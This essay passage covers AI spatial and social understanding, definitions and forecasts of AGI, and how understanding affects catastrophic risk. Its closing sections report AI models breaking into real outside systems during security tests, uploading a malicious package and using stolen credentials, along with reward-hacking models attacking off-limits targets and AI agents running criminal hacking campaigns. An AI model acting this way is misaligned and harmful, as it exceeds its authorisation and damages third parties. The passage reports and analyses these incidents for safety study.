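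A system could know that objects persist and still lose track of how a room is laid out. VSI-Bench, which Jihan Yang, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2024, tests this with more than 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces. A typical question asks whether the washing machine would be to the left or right of someone standing at the stove and facing the table. People averaged 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%. The human average is low mostly because people are bad at estimating distances in metres; they scored around 95% on directions and routes. Prompting models to reason step by step in words didn't help, but having a model first sketch a map of the room helped it judge which objects were closest together.

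In November 2025, Cambrian-S, a model trained on a large collection of spatial videos, scored about 67% on VSI-Bench. But members of the same research group had shown that a model can get many of the answers right without watching the video, because rooms and furniture tend to come in standard sizes. Some of the gain may therefore come from better guessing. All of these scores are at least a year old, and the leading models of December 2026 would probably do better.

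### Is language enough?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks such failures are to be expected. He left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end. In Seoul in October, he argued that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He said language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than text.

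Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the ImageNet image collection, founded World Labs in 2024 on a similar belief. In a November 2025 essay, she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argued that AI needs spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, imagine and act in three-dimensional space. She and LeCun agree more on what language models lack than on how to provide it. World Labs generates detailed scenes, while LeCun considers most of that detail a waste of effort.

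Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the opposite view in 2023. He argued that text is a product of the world, so a model that predicts text well enough must come to represent that world. Some evidence supports this even for physical facts. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of Llama 2, which had learned only from text.

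Some of the evidence for LeCun's position is weaker than it looks. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) cites the Manhattan taxi model's trouble with detours as an example of what language models lack. But the same kind of network handled detours well after training on routes that wandered at random, so the problem was largely the choice of training routes. The comparison with teenagers leaves out the sixteen years they spend seeing and touching things before their first lesson. LeCun would agree, because that is his reason for training on video. But then the argument counts against learning from text alone, which leading models stopped doing some time ago.

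Researchers still disagree about whether developers can add physical understanding to a system that started with language or have to build it in from the beginning. Vision-language-action models try to add it, and the robot results above don't settle the dispute. 蒋 reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute criticizes the whole debate. She says that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has established what such a model should contain or whether it would produce general intelligence. The 2030 forecast may not depend on which approach is right, since a product can combine both, as Genie 4 already does.

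### What someone else believes

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. The standard test, which psychologists developed for children in the 1980s, involves a false belief. A boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child taking the test has to say where the boy will look for it. A child who answers "the drawer" has failed to separate what the boy believes from what is true.

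Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 new tasks of this kind, written by an assistant who didn't know the study's purpose. Each task had eight versions. In some, the character had seen or heard about the change, so the belief was true and the right answer was different. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions right, which would rarely happen by guessing. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

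Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that a model that succeeds on a familiar story can fail when the story changes slightly. In one such story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still often answered that the person believed the bag contained chocolate.

This apparent mistake about minds may have happened because the model didn't understand that people can see into a clear plastic bag. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model trained only on text has never seen anything through clear plastic. Knowing what someone believes often requires knowing what she could see from where she stood, so a system with a poor grasp of space will also make mistakes about people.

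Newer models solve the classic false-belief tasks. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how they do it, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. They used causal mediation, which tests whether a particular part of a network contributes to its answer. One group of components in the middle layers tracked whether a representation still matched the current state of the world. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer.

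The middle group doesn't seem to be specifically about minds. Sahin and colleagues also used stories about out-of-date photographs. If someone photographs a cat on a sofa and the cat then walks off, the photograph still shows it there, but a photograph has no beliefs. People seem to treat false beliefs and out-of-date photographs differently. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found in 2003 that a region near the back of the brain responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs.

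General machinery isn't necessarily a defect, and the study doesn't rule out other components that deal only with beliefs. Recognizing that a belief is out of date is also only a small part of understanding someone. It explains why the boy opens the cupboard, but not why he hid the chocolate from his mother.

### What people mean, and where they come from

People often mean more than they say. A guest who remarks that it is cold may be asking the host to close the window. To work out the implied meaning, a listener has to consider why the speaker would mention the cold. Cultural knowledge, meaning familiarity with a group's customs and expectations, narrows the possibilities.

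CulturalBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, tests the factual side of this with 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. People scored 92% on its hard version, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored about 62%. Models did worst on North Africa, South America and the Middle East. They also struggled with questions that had several correct answers, such as which utensils people in China usually use.

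Knowing a custom is different from acting on it. In *We Politely Insist* (2025), Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested models on the Iranian custom of taarof. For example, a taxi driver may refuse the fare but expect the passenger to insist on paying. The researchers wrote 450 short scenes, had models play one of the roles, and checked whether their replies followed the custom.

In scenes that called for taarof, native Persian speakers responded appropriately 82% of the time, while the models did so 34% to 42% of the time. People with no Iranian background scored 42%, the same as the best model. Most of Llama 3's replies were polite by the usual English standards, so someone who doesn't know the custom could easily miss the mistakes.

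The language of the prompt made a very large difference. DeepSeek V3 scored 37% in English and 69% in Persian. Its weights were the same, so it had evidently learned a good deal about taarof from Persian text but failed to apply it in English conversations. Further training on examples raised Llama 3 from 37% to about 80%, which suggests that developers can fix a known gap fairly easily, but they would first have to find it, and there are a great many customs. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well score higher.

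### The table beside the armchair

Suppose Mrs Karimi, who is 84 and grew up in Tehran, lives in Leeds with a household robot. Her carer, Tom, visits in the mornings. He sees a small table beside her armchair, decides she could trip over it, and tells the robot to put it in the hall. "Oh no," says Mrs Karimi, "please don't go to any trouble."

The sentence alone doesn't show whether she agrees. She may be quite happy for the table to go and just be showing the politeness that taarof requires, or she may be refusing but be too courteous to contradict her carer.

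The furniture helps show what Mrs Karimi means. She leans on the table when she gets up at night, which the robot has seen and Tom hasn't. Without it, she would have to push herself up from a soft armrest or grab the curtain. She has a strong reason to want the table where it is, so it's more likely that she is refusing. Tom falsely believes the table is only in the way. He isn't entirely wrong, though, because the table is light and could tip over if she put her weight on the edge.

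The robot should leave the table alone for now and ask Mrs Karimi something that she can answer without seeming rude, such as whether she uses it to stand up. If she says yes, Tom could look for a sturdier table or have someone fit a rail. The choice is hers. In England, the law presumes that an adult can make her own decisions unless there is evidence that she can't, and Tom's job doesn't change that. (Whether the robot should tell Tom what it sees at night is a separate question about her privacy.)

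A robot with an excellent understanding of physics but no social understanding would carry the table safely into the hall. One with the opposite strengths might recognise the taarof, conclude that "no" meant "yes", and move the table too. Cultural knowledge can only suggest what Mrs Karimi might mean. She may have dropped the custom decades ago, and a robot that inferred her wishes from her surname would be stereotyping her.

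A text puzzle could contain the same facts and be much easier, because it would state that Tom doesn't know Mrs Karimi leans on the table and then ask what Tom believes. In her living room, nobody tells the robot this or asks it about Tom's beliefs. The robot has to have noticed what she did at night, kept a record of it, and seen that it is relevant to a conversation about tripping. Even an excellent theory of mind won't help if the robot's harness discards the previous night's video.

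Even a correct belief about someone may not affect what a system does. Yuling Gu and colleagues showed this in 2024 with SimpleToM, a set of very short stories. In one, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. More than 95% of the time, GPT-4o recognised that people in such stories didn't know about the problem. But it was right only about half the time when asked what they would do next, such as pay for the crisps or complain, and about 15% of the time when asked to judge whether their behaviour was reasonable. The gap was already smaller for OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers and got 84% and 60% on those two questions.

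Unlike a false-belief story, a live interaction also changes while the system is working. RoboJEPA's largest model needs several seconds to plan a few movements, and Mrs Karimi could reach for the table in that time. The robot's delay would affect people too, since Tom might conclude that it hadn't heard him and pick up the table himself.

Mistakes are easier to avoid or correct in a living room than in a puzzle, though, because the robot can ask a question, watch what happens and put the table back. Tests that allow only a single answer don't measure this ability, so they may underestimate a system that can recognize when it is unsure. They also overestimate a system that can answer only when someone else has picked out the facts.

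## Artificial general intelligence: definitions and forecasts

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on military technology. A few years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title. It was meant to distinguish machines that could do many kinds of things from chess programs, which could do only one. People still disagree about which things a machine must be able to do to count as AGI and how well it must do them, so whether a more capable robot is a step towards AGI depends on the definition used.

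### What each definition counts

OpenAI's charter, as Information Age quotes it, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, understanding matters only if it helps a system do work that someone pays for. Tom's morning visits count because he earns a wage, but they wouldn't if Mrs Karimi's daughter did the same things for nothing. "Most" is also ambiguous. A system that could do every desk job and no physical ones might meet the definition if we measured work by wages but not if we measured it by hours. The standard also changes over time, because once a machine does bookkeeping for pennies, bookkeeping is a smaller share of economically valuable work.

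*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rates generality separately, classing AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only "emerging", roughly as good as an unskilled person. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, so Ned Block's machine full of stored conversations could in principle earn a high rating without understanding anything. In practice, a system probably needs some understanding to meet the paper's requirement that a general system be able to learn new skills.

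Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by working out which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
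|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are long out of date, but the way the points are divided still matters. Understanding one's surroundings is not scored separately. Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete counts as general knowledge, theory of mind as reasoning, and noticing a physically impossible event as vision. Visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating a shape, is worth two points, and GPT-5 got neither. A system could therefore score close to 90 and still be useless in Mrs Karimi's living room. Touch is not scored. *A minimal dynamical model of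 human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the AGI definition leaves out six of the 16 broad abilities in an influential version of the theory, all of them physical or sensory.

A total can also hide a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the averaging instead, so that uneven abilities count against a system. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, the general form of such an average is

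AGI*ₚ* = [(*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *s*₁₀*ᵖ*)/10]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. With *p* = 0.5, GPT-5 falls from 57% to about 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 15%. As *p* approaches zero, both results approach zero because each model has zeros among the scores being averaged. Nobody has an independent reason to prefer one value of *p*, so the formula mainly shows that using the equally weighted average is also a choice.

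It is also unclear whether GPT-5's zero for memory should change if the harness saves notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Wu would credit the whole system with the memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition stops a developer from choosing a favourable subset of abilities, because it fixes the ten in advance, but does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. The definition measures breadth, and a system could have broad abilities without deep understanding.

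In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Morris. The list treats social cognition as a separate ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several. Many of the necessary tests didn't exist yet, so Google launched a public competition to build them, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

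Hassabis's definition of AGI requires much more than a well-educated adult can do. In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, published as IISc's *Fireside Chat*, he argued that AGI must have every human cognitive ability because the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he insists on "all" of these abilities and wants to see an Einstein, a Picasso or a Mozart. Legg splits AGI into two stages. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive things that people can typically do, a standard that nearly everyone alive would meet, though they would not meet Hassabis's. Full AGI can also do what the most exceptional people have done.

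Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in an October 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. Earlier AI systems did only the task their developers trained them for, but language models could discuss almost any topic in many languages and follow instructions for tasks that nobody had planned. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. On this view, language models were already general, and later progress has only improved their performance. Morris and colleagues similarly described the same models as general but weak. The dispute with Hassabis is therefore mostly about whether "general" should include a standard of performance, which no experiment can settle.

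### A model that has never heard of Einstein's theory

Hassabis has proposed a test for his version of AGI. At the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, he suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (the transcript misprints this as 1950). *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*, also gives 1911. 程 gives 1901 and says the system would have to reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. The transcript is the best evidence of what Hassabis said in February, though he may have used both versions of the test.

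The two versions are quite different tests. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, along with the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A model with the later cut-off would start with several of his clues, and would mainly have to find the equations for how matter curves space and time. A model stopped at 1901 would need easier mathematics, but it would have to drop the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone, with far fewer hints that the assumption was questionable.

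An examiner could check the 1911 version with numbers. Astronomers already knew that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun advances by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws can explain. In general relativity, the extra advance per orbit, in radians, is

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* give the orbit's size and shape. Over Mercury's 415 orbits in a century, this comes to 43 arcseconds. A model could cheat by tuning a formula to fit the known figure, so the bending of starlight would be a better check. Einstein's 1911 paper predicted that the sun would bend it by a little under one arcsecond, and the finished theory predicts about twice that. Nobody measured the effect until 1919, so the model would have to contradict the best-informed source in its own training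 data.

Benchmarks don't test this, because someone has already chosen the question. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, explains the difference using three kinds of reasoning. Deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had too little data for induction, and he couldn't deduce his axioms because they were the starting point. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a language model given the premises of Einstein's theory could have worked out the consequences, but is structurally incapable of proposing those premises itself. He suggests that a physically consistent world model could help by letting a system try out situations and turn what it finds into axioms.

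"Structurally incapable" now looks too strong. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiment, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But the AI combined existing ideas from the literature, and Erdős had supplied the question.

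There is better evidence of a gap in science. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave AI agents 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics, and checked whether the agents' proposed mechanisms supported 306 insights that experts had verified. The agents predicted data more accurately than human scientists did, but fell well short of them on insights. The model that learned the shape of orbits without learning about gravity showed the same pattern.

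Several people have tried versions of Hassabis's test, mostly without success. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and described to it observations that led to modern physics. It once suggested that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it usually only imitated the language of old physics. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a falling lift, which was a very large hint.

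Leaks of later text into the training data are a serious problem. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model whose training data was supposed to contain nothing from after 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents are often misdated. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after the cut-off reveal leaks. Wrong answers suggest there are none only if the model does well on earlier events, since a model that can't answer questions about any period will also appear to have no leaks.

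Even a clean failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model trains on, so the model might fail because it was weak in general, not because it lacked originality. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests also using artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would avoid the shortage of old text. If systems succeeded there but discovered nothing comparable in real physics, the remaining laws might be too complicated or too hard to test.

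Discovering general relativity would be an extraordinary achievement for a model, but it wouldn't show that the model has all human abilities. The same model could still fail to keep track of objects that are out of sight, such as a cup behind a toaster.

### The "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might look back on Astra as the model that began it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reported that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

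OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as a poorly defined and "irrelevant marketing term", though he still thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. He and Brockman disagreed more about whether declaring that AGI had arrived would mean anything than about what the models could do.

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. This is a fair objection under Hassabis's definition, which allows no such gaps, but it has little force under the one in OpenAI's charter, because employers rarely pay for such things. Walsh also said that ARC-AGI-3, the games benchmark Brockman had cited, covers only one part of intelligence. He agreed with Altman about the term, but thought it helped OpenAI raise money. Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, also has a commercial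 interest.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that OpenAI's charter counts care and ethical judgement only when someone pays for them. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at which tasks, and with what tools. She concluded that no definition is stable enough for judging whether Astra is AGI.

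That goes slightly too far. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is specific enough for anyone to test Astra against it, and for others to point out errors in the result. But there are several such definitions, and applying them would probably give different results. Neither kind of evidence Brockman named, computer use and ARC-AGI-3, shows that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so his claim isn't established even by his own company's charter. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, on the other hand, would say that AGI had already arrived about three years before his claim.

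### How the forecasts moved

程 describes Hassabis's forecast as getting steadily shorter, from five to ten years, to three to five years at the start of 2026, and then to two to three years in October. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, gives much the same account. Hassabis's earlier statements fit this account less well. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes an interview from January 2025, before the *60 Minutes* broadcast, in which he already said three to five years. IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026) reports that he said five to eight years in February 2026, and that spring he gave a rough date of 2030 in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*.

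| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| April 2025 | five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| February 2026 | five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| Spring 2026 | around 2030 | around 2030 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

Between April 2025 and October 2026, the middle of his range moved about three and a half years earlier, from late 2032 to early 2029. But the October 2026 midpoint was close to the one from January 2025. Spoken estimates are rough, and a change of a year or two between interviews may not reflect any new evidence. In 2010, DeepMind's founders described their company as a 20-year project, which points to 2030 as well.

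The AI Now Institute sees talk of imminent AGI as a way to make the technology seem inevitable. Lab leaders do have an interest in sounding close to success, but they also see unreleased models before anyone else, so ignoring their forecasts would be a mistake.

On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He has centred his forecasts on 2028 since at least 2011. His date is earlier than Hassabis's, but he is forecasting an earlier stage, so both could be right. It may be hard to tell whether Legg is right, because that will require an agreed test of what humans can typically do. The DeepMind framework he helped to write could become that test.

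According to the edited Chinese transcript in Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯* (2026), Hassabis said at MIT on 3 December that AGI might be only a few years away. He named two main gaps in current systems: they do very well on some hard tasks but make mistakes on basic ones, and they lack real originality. He said that coming up with the Riemann hypothesis is often harder than proving it. In February he had also listed continual learning and long-term planning as gaps.

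Inconsistency matters much more than originality for an assistant in the home. People learn to trust a system from the many times it is right, so they are unlikely to expect an occasional basic mistake about medicines. At MIT, Hassabis also said he was surprised by how easily AI had learned language, because he had expected it to need a deep understanding of abstract concepts first. Forecasts about AGI may be wrong in the same way if some impressive ability turns out to need less understanding than people assume.

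### Why deployment can't wait for AGI

People can gather evidence about the wide deployment of AI long before they know what rules they want. One could argue that judging this deployment should wait until AGI arrives, because AGI will change society far more than today's systems do and conclusions about today's systems will soon be obsolete. A more modest argument is that nobody can write good rules for something they don't understand. Hassabis said something like this about regulation in October, but he did not say it about gathering evidence.

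The argument works only if people can recognise when AGI has arrived. Someone who accepted Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition would have started judging in 2023, and someone who accepted Brockman's view would have started in September 2026. Someone who accepted Hassabis's definition would wait until at least 2028. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that there will be no sharp threshold, and that "AGI" has become shorthand for the expectation that something very disruptive is about to happen.

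Even a sharp threshold for AGI would be a poor guide to the risks of deployment. If ten million people a day ask an assistant about their medicines, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the assistant gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The harm depends on the error rate, the number of people asking, and whether a pharmacist catches the mistake, not on whether the assistant could also discover general relativity. An AGI that never left the laboratory would give the public no dangerous answers. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by what a system could do, not by whether anyone has deployed it.

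Some of AI's effects depend on capabilities more specific than AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run cyberattacks on power grids. They separately list AI that does nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, which also requires physical skills. A government that waited for AGI before preparing could be too late for the first two, and if it then expected mass unemployment as soon as AGI arrived, it might be years too early.

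## How deeper understanding changes catastrophic risk

An AI that could engineer a pathogen would have to understand a great deal of biology, and so would one that could design the vaccine. Much of the worry about deeper understanding comes from a short argument:

1. The better a system understands its situation, the better it gets at whatever it is pursuing.
2. Understanding does not settle what the system pursues.
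3. So deeper understanding can increase both the good a system does and the harm.

For example, a household robot that understands taarof can help Mrs Karimi say that she wants to keep her table, but a salesman's robot with the same understanding could sell her a new one because she is too polite to refuse.

### Testing the two premises

The first premise is usually true. The Manhattan taxi model with the better map, for instance, coped far better with closed roads. But a system needs more than understanding to have large effects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the simple idea that more capable AI means greater danger. They say that the danger from an autonomous system also depends on its access to the outside world, how long it can keep going, and how weak the safeguards are. They write the problem as a gap,

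*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

between what AI systems can do and what people can do to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, as they admit, so nobody can calculate *G*. AI that understands software well could also raise both, since it can find security flaws for attackers and for the people who fix them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a version of the second premise in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers disagree because they think anyone who fully understood why an act was wrong would be moved not to do it. Con artists are a difficult case for this view, since a skilled one understands the victim's feelings very well and still cheats them.

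In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the document describing the developer's tests of the model), Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

A comparison between two versions of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, is stronger evidence. Anthropic gave both a simulated hacking task that they couldn't complete honestly. The ordinary version never attacked an outside company's systems. A version that had learned to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic deliberately made the attack easy, so the test measured willingness rather than skill. The two versions presumably understood the situation about equally well, and the difference came mostly from what their training had rewarded.

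A reasonable objection is that many older stories about dangerous machines depend on the machine misunderstanding what people want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. A system that understands what people mean wouldn't make that mistake. Understanding also makes training easier, because it is hard to train a model to respect consent if it can't tell consent from politeness. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the company's more capable models on measures of alignment.

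The objection shows that understanding often helps, but not that it is enough. A system can know what people want and still do something else. Failures can also become rarer but more harmful. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling that model its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If *p* is the chance that a system acts against people's wishes and *h* is the harm when it does, the expected harm is *p* × *h*. Halving *p* while tripling *h* raises the expected harm by 50%.

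### Accidents: the break-ins of 2026

Deeper understanding should prevent many accidents caused by ignorance, such as recommending ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin. But it did not prevent a series of break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026.

In four incidents, Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it attacks a practice target to retrieve secret text. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the safeguards that stop released models from hacking were off.

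Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most serious. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept calling all this a simulation in its written reasoning.

Researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps. It could recognise the real internet, but it mostly failed to do so while pursuing the task.

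The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, but it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

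The other models failed differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It always stopped when researchers added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional one. Adding more signs of realism didn't change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of contact with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the user cut it to zero. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command to do so didn't work.

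A better understanding of its surroundings would probably have helped the research model most. Opus 4.7 missed the distinction between being able to reach a system and having permission to enter it. More understanding might have helped Mythos 5 very little, because the model made so little use of what it could already recognise.

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it found a contributing one. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but released one trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls this a mistake. Anthropic has also changed its view of the incidents. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures, and the company now says it relied too heavily on the models' stated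 beliefs. The evaluation group METR is investigating independently.

To see whether newer models would do the same, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and the less capable Sonnet 5 in 12%. These rates are a poor guide to real-world behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after their output had correctly described the environment as simulated. But the rates do show that good conduct doesn't simply rise or fall with capability. Such behaviour can also occur without a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

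### A fall from 48% to 0%

OpenAI's results look much more encouraging. In July 2026 the company disclosed that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment, in an incident that affected Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. It then built a test of whether a model given a nearly impossible hacking task would attack an off-limits target. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

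Astra's improvement over Sol could come from a deeper understanding of what its users would want, since Astra is more capable, or from changes in how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI altered the pre-training data and the way it graded answers, penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, and worked through examples of how its rules apply. OpenAI says it also trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. It did not build training exercises to match the new test, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised. The result can't show how much understanding contributed, because nobody tested a version of Astra with the same understanding and the old training.

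The zero did not carry over to every other test. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In OpenAI's test of whether models work around warnings, the rate at which they did so fell from 64% to 19%. Further progress isn't automatic. OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests.

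### Misuse

An obedient system pursues its user's goal, so its understanding helps whoever is using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. In most of the operations, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. These were the most notable cases, not typical ones, and almost none involved Anthropic's most capable models.

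Deeper understanding can also help a model recognise a harmful request. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at noticing dangerous intentions that become clear only over a whole conversation. But someone repairing a security flaw and someone exploiting it may ask exactly the same question, and even a model that understood conversations perfectly couldn't tell them apart if nothing they said revealed their intent.

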